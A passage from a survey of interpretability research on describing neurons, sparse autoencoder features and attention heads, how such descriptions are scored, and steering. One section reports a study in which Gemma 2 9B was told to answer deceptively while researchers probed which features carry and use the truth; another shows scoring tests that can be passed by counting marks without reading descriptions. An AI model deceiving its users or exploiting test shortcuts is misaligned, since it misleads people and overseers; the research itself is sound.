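Rules about pairs alone described most features fairly well, but this took around 100 rules per feature, and the fit was worse in later layers. Few people could keep that many rules in mind, although a computer can easily check them.

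In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) shortened such descriptions by allowing categories as well as exact words. Their notation can express "any time, followed by 'p.m.'" or "a colour word, but only in a political context". A language model writes the descriptions. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that write ordinary phrases, and they were about as accurate. The notation can join two meanings with "or", but the descriptions of features with many meanings were often incoherent lists, and the researchers say that the notation does not solve polysemanticity.

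They also tested whether people could use the notation. Twenty-four AI experts read descriptions of 12 features. For each feature, they wrote phrases that should activate it and one that should narrowly fail to. The experts did at least as well with the notation as with ordinary-language descriptions on nine of the features. The researchers had chosen features with accurate descriptions of both types, so the test measured readability. It doesn't show how people without training in AI would do.

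### Programs that replace attention heads

A program can combine order, counting, exceptions and arithmetic. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention heads. A head is a larger part of a model than a neuron. For each text, it produces a table with one weight for each pair of tokens, so it isn't a unit in the sense used so far.

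Claude Sonnet 4 received examples of a head's weights on short children's stories and wrote a program to predict the weights from the text alone. The researchers ran the program, showed Claude where it had done best and worst, and asked for one revision. They scored the programs with a version of IoU for numbers:

IoU = (sum of the smaller weight in each position) / (sum of the larger weight in each position)

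If a token gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to the previous one, and the program predicts 1.0 for the first, the IoU is 0.7/(1.0 + 0.3), or 0.54.

This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. The researchers then tested each head against all the programs written for its model and kept the best match. For 96% of GPT-2 small's heads, the best match had been written for a different head. The average IoU was 0.79 for Llama 3B. The paper gives two averages each for GPT-2 small (0.69 and 0.61) and TinyLlama (0.74 and 0.67). BERT's scores were lower, perhaps because its heads also attend to later tokens. A substantial fraction of heads remain poorly described, with scores below 0.6.

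The researchers then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 16% in the best case. Replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads with programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000%. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce performance.

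Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30% to 40% of heads. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because some heads do very little. Many of the best-matched programs just attend to the first token, which may be what a head does when it has nothing to contribute. The researchers therefore also deleted the same heads. On the multiple-choice questions, deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them with programs until roughly half the heads in GPT-2 small and a third of those in TinyLlama had been removed. For those heads, the results on these questions don't show that using the program is better than deleting the head.

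Perplexity is a more sensitive test. In GPT-2 small and Llama 3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting the heads at every level tested, so the programs capture something these models use. In TinyLlama, the two did not differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. The programs replace only the part of each head that determines which tokens it attends to. The network's own weights still determine what information the head passes on.

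The same procedure could work for a neuron, since a program would only have to return one number per token and could have a separate branch for each meaning. Hayes and colleagues did not try this. Neurons may be harder than heads, because many heads follow simple rules about position, while a program for a neuron that responds to cats would have to recognise mentions of cats. The graphs and rules are already simple programs for neurons and features, and both became less accurate in later layers.

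### Comparing the formats

| Format | What it can express | Can a machine check it without interpretation? | Can a lay reader read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formula | Combinations and exceptions, but not strength | Yes, once the concepts are labelled | Probably, if it is short |
| List of phrases | Almost anything, but loosely | No, someone must judge what fits | Yes |
| Weighted list | Several meanings and their strengths, but not conditions | Yes, once the concepts are labelled | The concepts, but the weights are easy to misread |
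| Graph or rules over exact words | Order and context, sometimes strength and number, but not broad concepts | Yes | A small graph, but not 100 rules |
| Notation with categories | Order, context and broad concepts, but not strength | Only the parts with exact words | Unknown, though AI experts can |
| Program | Anything that code can compute | Yes, by running it | Only with some knowledge of programming |

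The last column is mostly a judgement based on the formats themselves, since these studies did not test whether lay readers understood them. Oikarinen and colleagues employed ordinary online workers, but only to mark which pictures contained a single concept, such as "ground beetle", and never showed them a weighted list.

The third column also has a limitation, because a computer can calculate the score of "2.8 × cat + 1.2 × car" exactly only after a person or a model has decided which pictures show cats. Graphs of exact words don't need this step, but they can't express "cat" as a concept.

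One compromise is to give the computer a program and the reader a short summary of it in plain language. The summary would need its own test because, like the simplified drawings of the word graphs, it could lead readers to wrong predictions even if the program were perfect.

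## Faithfulness as predicting when a unit fires

A description is predictively faithful if a person who knows only the description can predict which inputs make the unit fire. Formulas, phrases, weighted lists and programs all allow such predictions, so studies could in principle compare them using one score. But studies use many different scores, and some stay high even when a description is badly wrong.

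### Precision, recall and scores that combine them

We have already used hits, where the description fits an input and the unit fires, and extras, where the description fits but the unit does not fire. A *miss* is the opposite error: the unit fires, but the description does not fit. These three counts give four common scores:

precision = hits / (hits + extras)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + extras + misses)

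IoU = hits / (hits + extras + misses)

Precision falls when a description is too broad, and recall falls when it is too narrow. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low. F1 and IoU rank descriptions in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Correlation also works when activations and predictions vary in strength. For activations a and predictions p on n inputs,

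correlation = sum of (a − mean of a) × (p − mean of p) / (n × standard deviation of a × standard deviation of p).

Here are the scores for the toy unit, which fires on six of 20 pictures. For the correlation, its activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

| Description | Pictures that fit | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
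| (cat OR car) AND NOT night | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| animal or vehicle | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| anything at all | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 | undefined |

"(cat OR car) AND NOT night" and "animal or vehicle" both have a recall of 5/6, because they cover the same five pictures and miss the sofa. Recall does not penalize a description for being too broad, so even the uninformative "anything at all" has perfect recall. Precision and IoU do, and because "animal or vehicle" also fits seven pictures on which the unit does not fire, its precision is only 5/12 and its IoU 5/13.

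Many studies measure only one side of this. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that showing people a unit's top inputs and asking whether the description fits them amounts to measuring recall. La Rosa and Gilpin's alignment ratings were of this type, which helps explain why "bird" did so well. Dalal and colleagues measured something close to precision when they searched for pictures of a label and counted how many activated the neuron. (Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept instead of treating the description as a prediction about the unit.)

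### An audit of the best-scoring phrases

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured the precision and recall of the phrases that GPT-4 wrote to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers chose 300 neurons at random from those whose phrases had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, list 20 words or expressions that fit each phrase and write a sentence containing each one. They then checked whether the neuron fired. They also checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for words that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the phrase.

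Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. On average, the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the words that fit their phrases, and the phrases missed half of the words that made the neurons fire. The phrases contain information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.

Some of the errors are surprising:

- A neuron described as firing on days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".
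- A neuron for four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003".
- A neuron for reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

In each case, the phrase names a familiar category, but the neuron responds to only part of it. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that was said to respond to web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such descriptions. Texts written to fit this description did not activate the feature, but texts written to fit a narrower one, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

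The audit was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, since GPT-4 had written the phrases from the strongest activations. It also gave all 20 listed words equal weight, however rare they are in ordinary text. The precision of 0.64 therefore measures how well the phrase holds as a general statement, and a reader who applied the phrase to ordinary text might be wrong more or less often.

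### Why a high simulation score did not help

Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. The simulation scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The simulation score may therefore still separate good phrases from terrible ones, but it does not help a reader choose between phrases that have already scored well.

A poor phrase can get a top score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its phrase is "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues calculated the simulation score from ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the phrase correctly predicts that the neuron fires there. Its prediction can be wrong only if one of the random passages contains "2001".

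If a share q of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q when q is small. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the phrase can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names. A test that deliberately includes sentences with "2001" would reveal the mistake.

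The audit also tested whether groups of neurons with similar phrases do better than single neurons. A simple classifier trained on the activations of 16 such neurons raised F1 to 0.73, but one trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. At that size, most of the improvement came from using more neurons rather than from choosing them by their phrases.

### Two tests for the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 scores to see which ones can detect a wrong description. They started with a unit and a correct list of the inputs that contain its concept, then damaged the list in two ways:

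- In the *missing-labels test*, they removed each label with a probability of one half, as if the description were too narrow.
- In the *extra-labels test*, they added labels to random inputs until there were about twice as many, as if the description were too broad.

A useful score should fall in both tests. A fall of just over 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough, but it had to happen for more than 90% of units. The tests covered real units in image and language networks and simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

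Many scores fail because most units fire rarely. Suppose the toy unit's six pictures are part of a set of 20,000, and the unit fires on no others. A perfect description fits exactly those six, and every score below starts at 1:

| Score | Three labels removed | Six wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean activation difference | above 0.999 | 0.50 |
| AUC, ranking pictures by activation | above 0.999 | 0.75 |
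| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AUC, ranking pictures by fit | 0.75 | above 0.999 |
| Accuracy | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

*Mean activation difference* is the average activation on pictures that fit the description minus the average on those that do not. Removing three labels adds three pictures that activate the unit to almost 20,000 that do not, so the average for that group barely changes. *Accuracy* is the share of pictures for which the prediction is right, and it stays high because the unit is inactive on nearly all of them.

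AUC has two versions. The first ranks pictures by activation, and Bykov and colleagues used it for formulas while PRISM used it for phrases. The second measures how often a picture that makes the unit fire fits the description better than one that does not. Missing labels barely affect the first version, and extra labels barely affect the second.

Five of the 18 scores passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is like correlation but does not subtract the averages first. AUPRC summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs for how well an input must fit the description.

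Correlation passed only when the inputs were sampled at random. When half the sample came from the highest activations, as in Bills and colleagues' method, correlation fell in only 60% of the extra-labels tests on real units, compared with 99.9% for random samples. The year 2001 example is one case of this problem.

### What this means for units with several meanings

If a unit fires for cats or cars, the description "cats" is correct but incomplete. Precision, mean activation difference and the first version of AUC may therefore fail to reveal a missing meaning.

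Studies that use generated texts or pictures still have a reason to choose these scores. In PRISM's test, for example, some of the ordinary texts may also contain the concept that Gemini wrote about, so the labels are incomplete. A score that is unaffected by missing labels avoids this problem, but it also doesn't drop when a description leaves out some of a neuron's meanings. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining precision on generated inputs with recall on existing ones, as the audit of GPT-4's phrases did.

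They also tested the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, with 0.88. F1 and IoU reached 0.81, barely above precision at 0.80, perhaps because they reduce every activation to firing or not firing. Correlation reached only 0.66 when computed on the top-and-random samples.

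IoU passed both tests, but it can still be high for a formula that is almost always true, as with unit 473 in Mu and Andreas's language network. The tests start from a correct description and damage it, so they don't show what score a description would get if it was never close to correct.

### Asking people about more than the top activations

To calculate a correlation from human judgements, researchers need to know which pictures in the whole dataset contain the concept. Collecting these judgements for one description and 50,000 pictures would cost about $600. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced this cost in two ways.

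First, they showed people the pictures that matter most for the correlation, mainly those where the activation is far from average and the concept is probably present, according to SigLIP. One picture in five came from a purely random draw, in case SigLIP was wrong. The calculation corrects for the uneven selection. If the program is ten times as likely to choose a picture as a random draw would be, that picture counts a tenth as much. Choosing pictures this way reduced the number needed by a factor of about 13.

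Second, they allowed for mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. These mistakes matter most for rare concepts. If one picture in 1,000 shows a lobster, a single rater with this error rate would wrongly report a lobster in about 230 pictures for every picture that has one.

A majority vote among three raters helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. The researchers instead used Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely a picture is to contain the concept. Suppose that estimate is 5%. If two raters say yes and one says no, one yes cancels the no, and the other changes the odds from 5:95 to (5 × 77):(95 × 23), or a probability of about 15%. If all three say yes, the probability is about 66%. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases.

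Together, the two methods made the study about 40 times cheaper. For $2,160, the researchers tested 1,000 neuron-description pairs, with 180 pictures per pair and three raters per picture. They compared five description methods on 100 neurons in each of two image networks, using only one-concept descriptions.

The descriptions predicted neurons' activations poorly. Oikarinen and Weng's method for weighted lists, limited to one concept, did best, with an average correlation of 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Two methods in which language models write the descriptions did no better than simpler ones. The researchers suggest that these methods focus too much on the highest activations and vary more in quality.

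The winning method's lead is less certain than the finding that scores are low. SigLIP helped write that method's descriptions and also supplied the prior estimates used to combine the ratings. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) reports that when every picture had the same prior estimate, the method's average correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.13 in one network and from 0.25 to 0.10 in the other. It still ranked first, but its lead over the second-best method was no longer statistically significant.

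Raters saw only single concepts, so the study does not show how much better a good list of several meanings would do. Asking about several concepts would take more work, because people would have to label each one.

### Detection and fuzzing

For language models, simulation takes a lot of compute because the scoring model has to predict an activation for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a description can be used to predict if a feature fires. They consider this more important than predicting how strongly it fires, because sparse autoencoder features are inactive on almost all text.

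In *detection*, a language model reads the description and several texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones the description refers to.

Fuzzing and detection can give different results. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" in texts about rivers, and its description is "the word 'bank'". In fuzzing, the marks are on "bank" in the texts that activate the feature and on random words in the others, so the description works well. In detection, the description would wrongly match texts about money that contain "bank", if the test includes any.

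The test may not include any texts that mention a bank without activating the feature. In EleutherAI's first account of these tests, the non-activating texts were a random sample, and few random texts mention a bank. Similarly, "days of the week" would score almost as well as "Wednesday" for a feature that fires only on Wednesday. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds a harder comparison, using texts on which a similar feature fires but the feature being tested does not.

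### A rule that beats the language models without the description

A scorer might also infer the right answers from how the test was built. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each test normally has 25 short excerpts, 20 of which activate the feature.

In the first 20 excerpts, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest. In each of the other five, which lack the feature, it marks as many random tokens as the average number of active tokens in the first 20, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens that the program leaves unmarked, so the five excerpts without the feature usually have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the first 20.

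Chen's rule outputs "no" if an excerpt has exactly the fixed number of marks and "yes" otherwise, without using the description or the excerpt's words. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of excerpt, was 0.969, where guessing would give 0.5. The language models given the descriptions scored 0.838.

The rule had one unfair advantage, because Chen supplied the fixed number of marks for each test. Another version doesn't need that number. It answers "yes" if an excerpt has fewer marks than the most heavily marked excerpt in the test. Chen found this version after seeing the first results, then tried it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 tests for a different model, Gemma, the difference was too uncertain to show whether the rule or the language models did better.

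The stored tests also don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the excerpts in every test, which suggests it is right.

### Did the language models use the shortcut?

The rule's success does not show that the language models counted marks. Chen looked at excerpts that activated the feature but had a number of marks typical of excerpts that did not. A model that counted marks should have rejected these more often, and neither of the two main language models did. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to use whether the middle token was marked. Activation is usually highest in the middle of an excerpt, and Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an excerpt whose middle token was unmarked.

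Chen then rebuilt the tests so that excerpts without the feature had the same patterns of marks as those with it. The counting rule fell to 0.499, no better than guessing. When Chen reran Llama 3.1 70B on both versions, its score differed by only 0.001, so it had not depended on the marks. The original tests could not show this, because a scorer that only counted marks would have done even better on them than Llama.

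Other scores have similar shortcuts. For simulation on the same GPT-2 features, predicting an activation of 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73. When Chen cut excerpts at random positions, the correlation fell to 0.003. On these excerpts, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.33 with the correct descriptions and 0.01 with descriptions of other features, which is good evidence that it used the descriptions.

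For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues described, Chen calculated how well someone could predict a neuron's activations by knowing only each passage's average activation. The correlation would be 0.29, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's predictions. This calculation uses the real activations, so it couldn't serve as a scoring method, but it shows that someone could get a moderate simulation score without knowing which words activate a neuron.

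In a test planned in advance, Jev's scores on the stored excerpts agreed more closely with its scores on the randomly cut ones than with the shortcut, so Chen does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. But the test may have been too weak to detect a problem. When Chen added a shortcut for half the features, the test never detected any harm, but the shortcut had barely changed the ranking.

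### Scores for single units change from one test to the next

A score can also depend on which texts happen to be in the test. In a study of sparse autoencoder features from two language models, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the same tests with different texts, description writers and wordings. They measured reliability as

reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within the same feature).

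A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. Values below 0.5 are usually considered poor, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The two figures in each cell are for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
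| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection scores were the most stable overall, but they still depended heavily on the texts. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Fuzzing scores changed even when a description was reworded without changing its meaning.

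Averages over many features were much steadier. On Pythia, the average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. An average can therefore look reliable even when the individual scores are mostly noise. Someone studying a particular unit can't assume that a good score on one set of texts will recur on another.

Some differences between collections are legitimate, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but this can't explain differences between random draws from the same collection. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model and studied one layer in each language model, so results may be more or less stable with other scoring models or layers. Checking stability also wouldn't reveal a shortcut like Chen's, since counting marks could work equally well every time.

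Even a stable low score has several possible causes. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores depend on both how interpretable a unit is and how well the descriptions were written and judged.

### Conditions for a sound test

A sound test of whether a description predicts a unit's firing should meet six conditions:

1. The researchers use new inputs, which played no part in writing the description or choosing it from several candidates.
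2. The inputs include ordinary ones, ones from the whole range of activations and near misses, such as "Thursday" for a unit that may respond only to "Wednesday". If near misses are more common in the test than in ordinary use, the score either corrects for this or appears separately.
3. The test treats a list of meanings as one prediction, and the score falls both when a meaning is missing and when a phrase is too broad. Reporting precision and recall separately also shows which error is more common.
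4. People, or a model that did not help write the description, decide which inputs fit it, and the researchers estimate how often these judgements are wrong.
5. The description does better than one taken from another unit, and better than the best rule that ignores descriptions altogether.
6. The researchers repeat the test with new inputs and report how much the unit's own score changes.

The test also needs enough examples of each meaning and each exception. The formula "((cat OR car) AND NOT night) OR sofa" matches all 20 toy pictures, but only one of them shows a sofa and only two show a cat or car at night. A proper test would need new pictures of sofas in several colours and of cats and cars at different times of day.

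## Faithfulness as the unit's effect on the output

A description can predict perfectly when a unit fires and still mislead readers about how the unit affects the model's output. Suppose a neuron fires whenever a text mentions a year, but the model's answers to questions about years stay the same when researchers change the neuron's activation. The model doesn't use the neuron to answer these questions, even though the neuron carries information about years. Later layers may not use the neuron's output, or may get the same information from other neurons.

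Scores for predicting when a unit fires measure only the information the unit carries. To find out what the model uses, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change a unit's activation and observe the effect on the output. Hayes and colleagues did something similar when they replaced whole attention heads with programs.

### Features that carry the truth and features that affect the answer

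In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the information a model carries can differ from the information it uses. They told Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They also used a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether a statement is true.

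The researchers ranked the layer's sparse autoencoder features by how closely each feature's direction matches the probe's and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to the feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for matching the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

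Some of this difference was inevitable, because the researchers had picked the first group partly for its influence on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. A feature can also match the probe's direction without being active on these statements. When the researchers took activity into account, 16 features chosen only for their contribution to the probe's reading changed 17.6% of the answers. The information a feature carries can therefore be a useful guide to what the model uses, but the researchers needed an intervention to tell which features mattered.

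### Swapping an activation between two prompts

An *interchange intervention* tests whether a unit passes on a particular piece of information. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates it with the prompt "The year after Y is" and a neuron described as firing on years:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and check that it answers 2024.
2. Run it on "The year after 2000 is", check that it answers 2001, and record the neuron's activation.
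3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. The model computes everything else as usual.
4. Look at the answer. If it is 2001, the neuron carried the year in a form that the model used. If it is still 2024, the swap made no difference.

The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the second prompt's answer.

The year prompt is only an illustration. For the experiments, the researchers chose six concepts that covered 27% of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. They wrote two tasks for each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and used only prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly. Each task had 256 prompt pairs.

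For each task, the researchers swapped the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping the same number of random neurons. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but still much worse than neurons the researchers had picked by their actual activations. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Using GPT-4's descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would therefore usually work no better than choosing at random.

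A neuron can fail this test even if its description is accurate. For example, a neuron that fired equally strongly on every year would fit the description "years" perfectly, but swapping its activation for 2023 with its activation for 2000 would leave the activation unchanged. The experiments had this limitation because both prompts in a pair always contained an example of the concept. But the test was not impossible to pass, since neurons chosen by their activations, which GPT-4's descriptions had failed to identify, did much better on it.

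An intervention can also miss a real effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an example from a small test model, in which a learned direction matched a known feature but pointed the opposite way. Steering along it pushed the output below 0, and the model replaces negative values with 0, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

### A single neuron may be too small a part

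A model may spread a concept over many neurons, which could explain these results. If 100 neurons encode the year and researchers change one, the other 99 still encode the original year, so the answer may well stay the same even if the changed neuron contributes to it.

The results for groups support this. Swapping all the neurons in the first layer had strong effects. The 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept, about 1,280 of the layer's 6,400, accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, swapping neurons had an effect only when it was done in several consecutive layers at once.

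This supports the idea that neurons matter, but not the descriptions of single neurons. If an effect requires hundreds of neurons, a description of one of them can't explain the answer. It could be part of a description of the group, but the group description would need its own test.

### Editing the input according to the formula

Mu and Andreas changed the input instead of the activation. They studied units in the last hidden layer, whose weights determine how much each unit adds to the score of each possible answer. They looked for a unit that contributed strongly to an answer for a questionable reason, then used its formula to edit an input by hand. They call the results *copy-paste* examples because many are made by pasting part of one picture into another.

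One unit that supports the answer "swimming hole" has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto". Another unit supports "clean room" and also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". In the language network, they used the "nobody" unit and changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The network then wrongly answered that the sentence contradicted a description of three women preparing a meal.

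Mu and Andreas chose these examples and did not report how often such edits work, but they varied the size and position of the pasted pictures. Pasting in the igloo was "quite reliable" unless the igloo was very small, while pasting a cradle into a street to get "fire escape" worked less consistently.

A success rate would also need a baseline, since pasting anything into a picture can change the network's answer. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) automated the search for patches that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Its control patches, which were ordinary patches cut from the middle of pictures of the target class, succeeded 10.4% of the time.

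Even a reliable edit would not show that the described unit caused the change, because an igloo changes the activations of many units. The blue water example also worked on several other networks, which don't contain this unit. Mu and Andreas conclude that these networks picked up the same bias from their training data. The formula is therefore useful for finding mistakes in a network, but it is weak evidence about the unit's role. A stricter test would paste in the igloo while holding the unit's activation at its original value. If the answer still changed to "clean room", the unit was not needed for the change. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

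### Describing a unit by the words it promotes

Another approach is to write the description from the unit's effect in the first place. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this for language models:

- **From the weights.** A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix to get a score for every word. Multiplying the unit's direction by the same matrix shows which words the unit favours. This takes a single multiplication, but it ignores anything that later layers do with the unit's output.
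- **By intervention.** The researchers raise the unit's activation on 32 random pieces of text and record which words' scores change most.

In both cases, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turns the list of words into a short description.

Describing both when a feature fires and how it affects the output can reveal more than either description alone. For example, one feature fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words related to war. "Business" would be a good description of when it fires, and "war" of what it does. Together they suggest that the feature helps to produce expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

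To test descriptions of a feature's effects, the researchers raised the feature's activation while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". A judge model then read the description and three sets of texts, one from the described feature and two from other features, and chose the set that best matched. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts, 57% with descriptions based on the weights, and 55% with descriptions based on interventions.

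The order reversed on the test of what makes a unit fire. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, 86% of the descriptions based on activating texts passed, compared with 71% and 74% for the other two kinds. Descriptions that combined both sources generally did best on both tests.

Both tests are easy to pass for a unit with several meanings. The first requires only that the judge can tell the feature from two others, so a description can pass while omitting some of the feature's effects. The second requires only that the unit respond more strongly, on average, to sentences that fit the description than to neutral ones, so, like precision, it can't detect a missing meaning.

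### Detecting a word and producing it

*Steering* means raising or lowering a unit's activation to change what a model writes. People often choose a feature to steer by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this is a poor way to choose.

The researchers listed the 20 words that each feature's weights promote most and calculated two scores. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating words that are on this list. The *output score* measures how much the probability of a word on the list rises when they strongly amplify the feature after a neutral prompt.

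In Gemma 2, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost 0. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it led the model to write about a girl and her messy hair. High input scores were most common in the first half of the model, and high output scores in the last third.

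Arad and colleagues conclude that some features mainly detect patterns in the input and others mainly influence the output. Their results show that a feature can fire reliably on a word and be nearly useless for producing it. But features with high output scores aren't necessarily poor detectors, because a high input score requires a feature to fire on the same words it promotes. The business feature that promotes "war" could detect business texts perfectly and still get a low input score.

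Choosing features by their output score improved steering. On a benchmark that rates steered texts from 0 to 2, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The nearly threefold improvement that the researchers report is relative to an earlier study's lower scores for the same method. Simply asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07 in both layers.

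### Do interpretability scores predict useful steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole sparse autoencoders instead of single features. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. For each autoencoder, they measured interpretability with a detection test of its features' descriptions, and how well the features worked for steering.

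The rank correlation between interpretability score and steering performance was 0.30. In a random pair of these autoencoders, the one with the higher interpretability score is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger for autoencoders with about 50 active features per token (0.54) and absent or slightly negative for those with more than 500.

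The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next word when amplified. This raised the average steering score for the smallest model from 0.13 to 0.33 out of 2. An autoencoder's gain from this selection was almost uncorrelated with its interpretability (−0.07). Wang and colleagues infer that interpretability doesn't matter among the features that steer best. The data don't fully support this inference, because the correlation used the percentage improvement, not the final score, and an autoencoder that steered badly at first had more room to improve.

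### A label that names a condition and not a lever

Even a steering test can mislead if it uses only one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) therefore steer a single feature, several features together or a random direction, each at several positive and negative strengths.

One feature in Qwen3 1.7B, a small language model, fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". If the label also named a lever, raising the feature should produce more disclaimers and lowering it should produce fewer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted the answers with a disclaimer:

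| Change to the feature | −1000 | −500 | None | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, but only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

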